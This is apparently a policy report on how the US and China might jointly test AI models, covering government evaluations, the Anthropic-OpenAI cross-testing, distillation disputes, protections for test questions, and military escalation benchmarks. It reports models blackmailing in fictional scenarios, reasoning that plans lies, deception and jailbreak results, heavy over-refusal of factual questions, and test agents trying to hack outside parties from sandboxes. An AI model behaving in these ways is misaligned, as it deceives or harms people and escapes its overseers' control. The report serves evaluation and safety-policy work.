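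Neither organisation has the standing of a government tester. Chinese state media do publish national comparisons, but they use a different measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. This can be consistent with Washington's figure of eight months, because 3% of a benchmark score can take that long to gain, especially near the top of the scale. Without that explanation, a reader who sees both figures could easily think that one side is lying.

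### What each government tests for at home

In domestic testing, the US government mainly wants to know whether a model could help someone attack the country. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities. The chemistry benchmark the center built with Scale AI has 600 questions about work that could be harmless or harmful, depending on who is asking. FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 models tested were right about half the time on average, and usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The voluntary pre-release testing under the June executive order covers only closed models, as the news site Domino Theory points out, so officials get access to a Chinese open-weight model only when the public does.

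Under binding measures from 2023, companies in China must submit their models to the internet regulator for content security tests before offering them to the public. Beijing is now adding subjects other than content. The industry ministry has started work on a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and invented facts, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, also lists the risks that models will deceive their testers, break out of test environments or improve themselves.

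But the framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework gives independent testers no enforceable right to watch a model being trained. He also said that the binding rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing such a service. So a Chinese open-weight model could be released worldwide without a mandatory government test in either country.

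*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, another of Z.ai's models, said yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and added that the United Nations and others had documented the abuses extensively. That answer would count in the model's favour on CAISI's old political test, but a Chinese content examiner would almost certainly fail it. One answer does not decide a whole examination, and Z.ai's service in China may well block such replies before users see them. Even so, the two governments could not use this question in a joint test, because their answer keys would contradict each other.

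### How people in both countries read the reports

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek report as a victory. He called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the word "adversary" and framed the report as part of the "tech war". CAISI has done little to correct this impression. NIST (2026) lists CAISI's tasks as including tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". A Chinese company has little reason to expect a neutral evaluation from an office that also promotes its American rivals.

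CAISI's findings are fairer than its publicity. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. By May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and listed this among its main findings. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. An office that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left these results out.

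The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap where CAISI showed a widening one. This is a reasonable objection to the trend line, which depends on which benchmarks CAISI includes and how it weights them, but it applies less to the individual scores. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 should also be read with care, since Anthropic sells competing models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past those of Anthropic's own protected models.

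The Chinese government does not seem to have responded directly to CAISI's reports. Its closest response came on 14 September 2026, when Reuters asked the foreign ministry about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. A spokesman said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The ministry would probably say much the same about a report on "adversary AI", although the spokesman was not talking about test results.

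In September the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 translated a CNAS report that urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The magazine's introduction said the supposed threats ultimately served to lobby for the suppression of China, but it also recommended the report as a guide to how Americans think about Chinese AI. The main purpose of a confidence-building measure is to learn how a rival thinks, so even a hostile report served part of that purpose, though it probably made its readers more suspicious.

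There is little evidence that Chinese developers act on the findings. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay may have been a response to CAISI's report, but nothing links the two. GLM-5.3 later refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, so if Z.ai did try to fix the weakness, it had little success. The Straits Times reported that the company did not immediately comment on those results.

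American officials may not learn much from the tests either. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have kept showing China behind, while people in Washington have kept describing it as catching up or even winning. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody could tell her. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, finding that Chinese models may differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations would not detect. This is possible, and researchers do study hidden flaws. But someone who starts from this position will take a bad result as proof and a good one as a sign that the test missed something, so a joint test would not reassure them.

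### Why open-weight models make a good first subject

An open-weight model is still the obvious choice for a first joint test, because neither government has to hand anything over. Chinese developers have already made their models available to American testers, and CAISI's reports already describe much of the testing method. The two sides would only have to agree to jointly run the kind of tests they now run separately.

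The main objection to joint testing is that CAISI can already test any Chinese open-weight model without Chinese help. Each side would learn very little about the models from a joint test, but a good deal about the other side's testers. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by about six months on how far behind one model is, and at present each can only publish its own figure. A joint team could run both sets of benchmarks with the same settings and see how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions.

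Publishing a model's weights also reduces the need to keep test questions secret. The released copy never changes, so it can't have been trained on questions written after its release. Suppose each team wrote 100 new programming tasks, ran all 200 on both models and then gave the other team its tasks and logs. If a model scored 50% on one country's tasks, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets would be about 7 points, so a gap of 15 points or more would be hard to attribute to chance. Such a gap would mean that one team had written harder tasks or that the tasks suited one country's models, and both teams could use the tasks and logs to find out which. CAISI cannot give DeepSeek its PortBench tasks in this way because it wants to reuse them on later models.

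OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 would make a good American and Chinese pair, since both came out in 2025 and a low score would now do little harm to either company. They are also fairly well matched. In CAISI's figures, DeepSeek V3.1 leads by 82.2% to 77.7% on a multilingual test of general knowledge, while gpt-oss leads by 49.5% to 40% on hacking tasks, which a joint test would leave out.

CAISI may be the biggest obstacle to joint testing, because it is instructed to treat Chinese models as those of an adversary. Some members of Congress would also see a joint test as an official endorsement of products they want Americans to stop using, and a Chinese company might quote a good result in its advertising. The two governments could reduce the risk of seeming to endorse a model by testing only old models and reporting only on the methods. They would also have to leave out closed American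 models, which Chinese testers have the most trouble examining on their own.

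## How a rival could test a closed model without obtaining it

Outsiders test closed models every day through the developer's service, without obtaining the model. A rival could do the same, though each side would still reveal some information to the other.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, the American competitors Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in parallel that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

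Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models without sharing their parameters. Each used the other's public API, the connection through which programmers send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the filters that normally screen requests to its own models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The two companies did not have quite equal access. Reasoning models such as o3 produce private reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic could not run tests that required reading it. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning, since its report includes excerpts. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's testing software did not work with it.

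In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude posed as users and invented situations for OpenAI's models to respond to. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic's researchers had expected, while o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. A separate set of fictional scenarios gave the models a reason and an opportunity to blackmail somebody. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their results could not be compared with those of the others.

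OpenAI found that Claude was very good at following its operator's instructions when a user tried to persuade it to ignore them, but was generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web search, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced its errors but made it less useful. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, that gave an agent an incentive to deceive the people it worked for. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deception, and OpenAI saw almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

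Each company's testing software put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's software made models call their tools by writing plain text in a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with that format in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's automated grader for one set of jailbreaks often marked Claude as failing when it declined a request tactfully instead of flatly. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that such grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on that set. The deception tests may have been biased against OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI had developed the tests against its smaller models. American and Chinese testers should expect similar distortions, since testers tend to build their tools around the models they know.

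Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid serious misunderstandings. No second round seems to have followed, although Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that the companies came close to a similar agreement in 2026. Bowman and colleagues had expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but wanted the software to be more standardised for the next attempt.

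### How far rival companies resemble rival states

Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the worries that two governments would have. Each risked being copied or looking worse than its competitor, and each had to judge a system whose internals it could not inspect. Their experience is therefore good evidence that black-box testing between rivals can find real faults. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because the companies had protections that governments lack.

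If OpenAI had used the exercise to copy Claude, Anthropic could have cut off its access and sued in an American court. Losing access was a realistic threat. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though the companies still published their joint exercise. An American company that suspected a Chinese institute of copying its model could also cut off access, but it would have little hope of compensation, and the dispute would probably become diplomatic.

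The companies also started with access that Chinese testers don't have. Anyone at OpenAI could ordinarily have paid to use a public Claude model, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A Chinese team would need an exception from Anthropic before testing, and quite possibly a licence from the US government.

The two companies could also tolerate a bad result. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and could tell readers that the new model had already improved on several of the faults Anthropic found. A government that learned of a serious weakness in its rival's newest model might keep the weakness secret to use later.

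### What each side gives away

The tester learns what the model can do and where it fails. OpenAI's report described which kinds of disguised request got past Claude most often and which rarely worked. Anthropic could use these findings to fix the weaknesses, but they would also have helped an attacker.

Held-out questions stop being secret from the developer as soon as the tester sends them, because the developer's servers have to process them. CAISI could not run its private programming benchmark on a Chinese company's closed service without revealing the tasks to that company.

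Elicitation can expose both sides' methods. A good tester reveals its best prompting methods to the developer by using them, and the developer may have to explain how to get the most out of its model if it wants a fair result. OpenAI had already published instructions for connecting its models to tools, so Anthropic could have avoided most of its 6% error rate without learning any secrets. With a newer agent, the necessary advice might be the know-how the developer hopes to keep from competitors.

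### The quarrel over distillation

American companies worry most about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They use the technique themselves to make small, cheap versions of their large models, but they complain that Chinese competitors distill American models without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The White House took up the complaint in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic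 says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the alleged total at more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency published a joint advisory on distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes the practice as central to how they build their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the distillation campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

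The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and said the United States was using distillation as a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* reported that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies over it. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese models' output. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3, and credits changes to the model's design.

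US Commerce Department officials had already raised distillation in private with Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times in November. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that companies as well as universities now train models on the output of American ones. It pointed out that distillation is not illegal.

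The Reuters review makes it hard to believe that distillation of American models is rare in China, but it does not confirm Anthropic's counts. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports the chip controls that its report defends. It says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but outsiders cannot check those records.

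Even if the counts are several times too high, the true numbers would still be far above what a simple test needs. Suppose two teams each ask a model 400 questions and together reserve another 200 for repeats and checks. That makes 1,000 exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and one answer.

| Activity | Exchanges | Compared with the simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test by two teams | 1,000 | 1 |
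| Anthropic's largest test, for one model | about 26,000 | 26 times |
| DeepSeek, as alleged | over 150,000 | 150 times |
| Moonshot, as alleged | over 3.4 million | 3,400 times |
| MiniMax, as alleged | over 13 million | 13,000 times |
| Alibaba, as alleged | over 28.8 million | 28,800 times |

The second row is an estimate. Bowman and colleagues report about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies from the tested model and 250 with 40 replies, apparently for each model. If so, testing all four OpenAI models took about 104,000 exchanges, over two-thirds of what DeepSeek allegedly collected. A cap on the number of exchanges would therefore quite easily separate distillation from a small question-and-answer test, but not from a thorough test of long conversations.

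A cautious developer would also let a rival's testers see only final answers, because a model's written reasoning makes good training material. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Withholding the reasoning would deprive testers of some useful evidence, because OpenAI found that o3's reasoning often included explicit plans to lie.

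A legitimate test can also look like distillation. Anthropic watches for large numbers of similar prompts concentrated on one narrow ability, and benchmarks often consist of such prompts. The September advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, though it also suggests informing legitimate researchers. If an American company altered its answers to a Chinese test team by mistake, the team would record false results and might reasonably call it sabotage. The developer should know which accounts belong to the test and promise in writing not to alter the answers those accounts receive.

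### Ways to protect the model and the questions

Black-box access with a cap on exchanges is the most mature protection, since companies already sell access to their models this way. The developer can also limit the length of answers, withhold the model's reasoning and close the test account on an agreed date. These measures don't hide the tester's questions from the developer or prove that the developer is running the same model it sells to the public.

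A cryptographic commitment lets others detect whether a team changed its questions after seeing some answers. The team puts its file of questions, together with a long random number, through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the questions. The team publishes the fingerprint before the test and the file and random number afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. The random number stops others from guessing a likely file and testing the guess against the fingerprint.

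Commitments have been in use for decades and can be made on any laptop. The United States and China have different official hash functions, but a team can publish one fingerprint of each kind. A commitment cannot show that the questions were good or that the testers reported every answer. A developer could commit to its model's parameters in the same way, but outsiders would still not know whether that model produced the answers. For some models, cryptographers can prove that it did without revealing the parameters, but for large models the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

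Secure hardware can keep both the model and the questions secret. Some processors encrypt the contents of a protected area, often called an enclave, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. The developer and the tester first agree on a program that runs the questions through the model and reports only a score. The chip then issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running, a step called attestation. Each side checks the statement before sending in its encrypted file, the model from the developer and the questions from the tester.

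OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and UK AISI. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The tester could get its results without receiving the model or showing its questions to the model's owner. Testing a current closed model would be much harder, because the model may need many chips working together, all of them protected.

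Enclaves are also weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors by tapping the connection to their memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Neither rival could therefore safely let the other keep the machine. Because the leading makers of such chips are American, a Chinese official would also have to trust that they had left no backdoor for American intelligence.

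A more basic difficulty is marking the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark inside an enclave, but a doctor or another AI model has to judge advice to a worried parent, and AI judges made many mistakes in the institutes' joint tests. An enclave that releases only a score would also prevent the two sides from reading transcripts together, which the institutes did to explain their differences. Such an enclave would suit a sensitive test in which both sides want a single number, but not a first test meant to compare methods.

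A neutral host in a third country is a less technical solution. This institution could pass questions and answers between the testers and the developer, keep the logs and remove anything that showed which team was asking, all without a copy of the model. Singapore did something similar when it ran most of the language tests for the other institutes, though with open-weight models and among friendly countries. No American developer is known to have used such a host to let Chinese government testers examine a closed model. The host would also become a target for spies from both countries, so it should hold as little information as possible. American and Soviet nuclear teams faced a similar problem with measuring equipment that could record too much, and fitted protective devices to limit what it recorded.

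These methods work best together. For a system as harmless as a medical chatbot, a capped account, published fingerprints and a neutral host should be enough. The two sides can leave the enclave until they test a system that justifies the effort.

### An invented test between two teams

Suppose an American company that sells a closed medical chatbot agrees to let an American team and a Chinese team test it. This example and its numbers are invented. A university laboratory in Geneva hosts the tests, and both governments have given permission. The questions cover drug doses and interactions, and all are in English so that translation does not complicate the results. Each team will run 400 held-out questions.

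The simplest plan is for each team to write its own 400 questions. If the chatbot gets 10% of them wrong, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which gives each team's estimate a 95% margin of error of about ±2.9 points. The margin for the difference between the two estimates is larger, about ±4.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5), because chance affects each team's choice of questions separately. If the American team found 10% of the answers wrong and the Chinese team 13%, the gap could easily be chance, and neither team would learn anything about the other's methods.

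Now suppose that both teams run the same 400 questions, having written 200 each. The Americans mark 40 answers wrong and the Chinese 52, so the rates are again 10% and 13%. This time they can compare the results question by question:

- Both teams mark the answer wrong on 36 questions.
- Only the American team marks it wrong on 4.
- Only the Chinese team marks it wrong on 16.
- Both accept the answer on the other 344.

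Only the 20 questions in the middle two groups contribute to the gap. If the teams' methods were equally strict, those 20 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time. The standard error of the difference is √20 / 400, or about 1.1 points, so the margin is now about ±2.2 points. The 3-point gap falls outside that margin, so the teams have found a real difference, and they know which 20 answers to read.

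Giving both teams the same questions makes the estimate of the chatbot's own error rate less precise. Two separate sets would give 800 questions in total and a margin of about ±2.1 points. With one shared set, the margin stays at about ±2.9 points because both teams depend on the same selection. That wider margin is acceptable in a test whose main purpose is to compare methods.

| Step | What the two teams see | What the developer sees | What the host sees |
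|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the version, settings, scoring guide and cap of 1,000 exchanges | The whole plan | The whole plan | The whole plan |
| 2. Write 200 questions each and publish fingerprints | Their own questions and the other team's fingerprint | Both fingerprints | Both fingerprints |
| 3. Exchange questions and check them against the fingerprints | All 400 questions | Nothing new | All 400 questions |
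| 4. Send the questions through the host | Their own prompts and the answers to them | All prompts and answers, without the teams' names | All prompts and answers |
| 5. Mark the answers and publish fingerprints of the marks | Their own marks | Fingerprints only | Fingerprints only |
| 6. Reveal the marks and compare | Both sets of marks, and all the logs | The draft report, and any dangerous faults | Everything |

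The fingerprints in step 5 stop either team from changing its marks to match the other's or to look stricter. By step 4 the developer has seen all the questions, so the teams should treat them as used and publish them with the results. For a second round they would write new questions about cough medicine, which is easy to do.

Before they begin, the teams agree on how to settle disputes. First they read the 20 disputed answers. Suppose that on 12 of them the chatbot gave both teams much the same answer, but the Chinese doctors followed a stricter guideline on doses for elderly patients. A panel of doctors from a third country marks those 12 again without knowing which team accepted them. On the other 8, the chatbot gave the two teams different answers, so the host sends each team's version of the question five more times, which takes 80 exchanges. If the chatbot's answers keep varying with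 both wordings, the difference was due to chance. If only the Chinese team's wording produces the mistake, the teams have learned that the wording affects the answer.

If the teams still disagree after that, they publish both scores and the reason for the difference. Neither government can block publication because it dislikes a score, but either can ask for a short delay if the test uncovers a dangerous fault that the developer needs time to fix.

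The Chinese team might also suspect that the company had supplied a more careful model than the one it sells. To check, the host buys an ordinary account without telling the company and asks 50 of the same questions. This would expose a crude substitution, but 50 answers are too few to reveal a subtle one. The 800 main exchanges, the 80 repeats and these 50 total 930, which is within the cap.

This test would cost little compared with almost any other joint project between the two governments. The company would reveal about as much as it does to a heavy user in an afternoon. It might still refuse, because a good result would bring it little credit and a bad one would make headlines in both countries. The governments would probably have to offer the company anonymity or choose a model it was about to retire.

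### Keeping test agents contained

Testing an agent is riskier, because an agent can act outside the test. In several cases in 2026, agents being tested tried to break into the systems of people who had no part in the tests. The attack on Hugging Face was the best known. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes others, including a British safety test in which models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties.

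One of the cases arose from a misunderstanding between two companies that had chosen to work together. Irregular was testing OpenAI's models in a sandbox, an area meant to keep a program away from other systems, and the sandbox had internet access to make the test realistic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the test would run. An American team, a Chinese team, a developer and a foreign host would have many more chances to misunderstand each other.

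The consequences could also be far worse. If an agent from a joint test attacked a Chinese hospital from an American server, network defenders who had never heard of the test would notice first and report an American intrusion. A measure that the governments had adopted to prevent misreading would then have caused a serious misreading, and they might have to use the new incident channel for the first time because of a safety test.

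A closed model has to stay on the developer's servers, so testers can't fully disconnect the test machine from the internet, which is the best precaution with an open-weight model. They can split the system instead. They put the agent's tools and files on an isolated machine, along with imitations of any websites it needs, and a single link carries text between that machine and the developer's service. The host controls the link and blocks all other traffic. The developer also has to turn off web search and any other tools on its own side, a step each partner could assume the other had handled.

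Before starting, the partners should write down what the agent may touch and who will watch it, and let any of those watchers stop the test without asking the others. The partners should try to break out of the isolated machine themselves before putting an agent in it. Both governments' network defenders need to know the test's dates and the addresses of its machines so they can recognise stray traffic quickly. The developer should leave its normal safeguards on. OpenAI said that its models had been running with reduced safeguards in the Irregular case. This is common when testers look for dangerous abilities, but it serves no purpose when testing whether a shop assistant gives wrongful refunds.

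## Testing practices for military AI

Misunderstandings are most dangerous between the two countries' armed forces, which are also the institutions least willing to share information with each other. The main proposals for military AI therefore do not go as far as joint testing. Unofficial groups have instead worked on how each country should test its own systems, which faults to look for, and how to define the terms.

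### How the 22 practices came about

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper recommending 22 practices for testing military AI. It took nearly two years of Track II talks between academics, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings also included former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, and some participants came from Russia.

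DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) very probably describes the same group, although it does not name the white paper. In May 2024 the American participants went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of testing standards. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

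The official said Chinese participants liked to begin with broad principles, so the Americans set up role-playing exercises between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, a weapon killed the other country's pilot because the weapon's algorithm had malfunctioned. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe a country that gave this explanation unless it had already done extensive work on safety and openness. The official thought the exercise persuaded the Chinese side to discuss details.

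In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether that meant one dead American.

The American participants met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous official assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind because a spy's report would reach the Chinese government faster. That attitude makes sense for testing methods the Americans wanted China to adopt, but it would not make sense for results from a real weapon.

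### What the practices require

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* gives the full wording of the practices, which are lettered A to V. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need.

Several practices aim to make tests realistic. Testers should use data from conditions as close as possible to those in which the system will operate, though they may add synthetic data because armed forces can rarely film enemy targets (A). They should test the whole system, including older equipment connected to it, as well as its parts (K). They should repeat the tests before each move to a different environment (D) and identify the new hazards there (L). For example, a navy that had tested an uncrewed patrol boat in a quiet northern sea would have to test it again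 before sending it to the crowded South China Sea.

Under practice H, testers should assess how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. For systems that include a language model, practice I requires testers to keep errors in weapons control and critical decision support within "negligible limits", and to specify those limits. Practice M calls for red teams to look for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control.

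Two of the practices would affect the other country directly. Under practice S, governments would consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, including what counts as serious, whether anyone from outside the country takes part, and how to protect secrets. The former official hoped such standards would reassure a rival that a country would find the cause of an accident and keep the system out of service until it had fixed the fault. Under practice T, governments would publish parts of their testing process, such as how they choose which components to test most rigorously and how they grade the severity of accidents.

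### What they leave out

The practices contain no numbers. Two governments could promise to keep errors "negligible" while one meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. The exchange about 75% safety makes this a realistic worry. The practices also give neither country a way to check that the other follows them, and they do not provide for joint testing. Practice S mostly lists questions that governments would still have to answer. This vagueness probably made agreement possible, but it also makes the agreement less informative.

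Neither government is known to have adopted the white paper. That same month, the Department of Defense published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Practice T recommends this sort of openness, but nothing shows that the Track II talks influenced the manual, which took effect on 9 December and must have been in preparation long before.

Americans have access to much less material on testing from the Chinese side. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the United States knew very little about how robust China's military testing was. Both governments have declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China officially endorses prudence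 and "human-centered" military AI, the kind of broad principles that the Americans in the Track II talks had tried to get beyond.

### The CSIS proposal to test for escalation

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposed a narrower commitment. Each country would test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. The tests would look for five faults:

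- a tendency to recommend escalation
- different advice for different countries in the same situation
- invented facts when information is uncertain
- vulnerability to prompts designed to mislead the system
- a tendency to push human decision-makers aside

Under the proposal, neither government would have to share model weights, source code, classified data or details of how its military works. The proposal calls for common benchmarks, so it would be parallel testing by a shared method, to use the term for civilian systems.

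The evidence behind it comes from two benchmarks that CSIS built with Scale AI. The earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country has rejected an old border treaty and wants its neighbour to renegotiate. The model must advise the first country either to accept the existing border or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers used the same scenario with different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico.

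| | Foreign-policy benchmark (2025) | Nuclear benchmark (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 400, with 100 on escalation | 151, with 76 on escalation |
| Questions after changing the countries | 66,473 | 9,514, including some with added sentences about the danger |
| Models | Seven, all from 2024 | Eight newer ones |
| Repeat runs | Five for closed models | Five for every model |
| Are the questions public? | Only examples | Yes |

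Some scenarios suit many more pairs of countries than others, so a simple average would give them too much weight. The researchers therefore calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged the rates:

escalation rate = (1/N) × Σ (kᵢ / nᵢ)

Here N is the number of scenarios, nᵢ is the number of times scenario i appears, and kᵢ is the number of times the model chose force in it. A scenario in which the model chose force 30 times out of 60 contributes 50%, the same as one in which it chose force once out of two times.

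Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the least likely to recommend escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, were the most likely. When the only options were force and no force, Qwen2, Llama 8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Escalation was the only one of the four fields in which the models differed significantly.

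CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* later added DeepSeek-V3, which behaved much like Gemini, Qwen2 and Llama 8B. Two of these four models are American, though CSIS presents the result mainly as a problem with Chinese models. Llama 8B also chose force far more often than Meta's larger Llama model, so the developer's nationality cannot explain much of the pattern.

### The nuclear results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the model most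 likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures conflict with what CSIS reported before the May summit. It said then that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, none of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS had described a study of seven models and the August paper covers eight, so the models or scenarios may have changed. Still, if American negotiators had cited the May figures in Beijing, they would have accused a Chinese company of something that the same researchers' published data did not show three months later.

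### Reading military behaviour from chatbot answers

The models' answers were also unstable. Each escalation question was run five times, with the options in a new random order each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question, all five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵), and at least four would agree on about 84%. In the actual results, at least four agreed on only 67%, so the models must have been fairly steady on some questions and very unsteady on others. An official who asked one of the unsteady questions only once would learn little about the model.

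Earlier studies had found similar problems. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which rewording a crisis changed models' decisions, and other research that casts doubt on whether answers to opinion surveys show that a model has stable views. They also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The researchers ran the 2025 benchmark only in English, so its results may not show how the same models would advise a Chinese officer working in Chinese.

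These scenarios also have no correct answer. A model that recommends force more readily to a country with a strong navy could be biased, or it could be giving sensible advice. The researchers did not give the same questions to diplomats or officers, so nobody knows whether a human adviser would have escalated less. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests, as a guess that needs testing, that models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they end.

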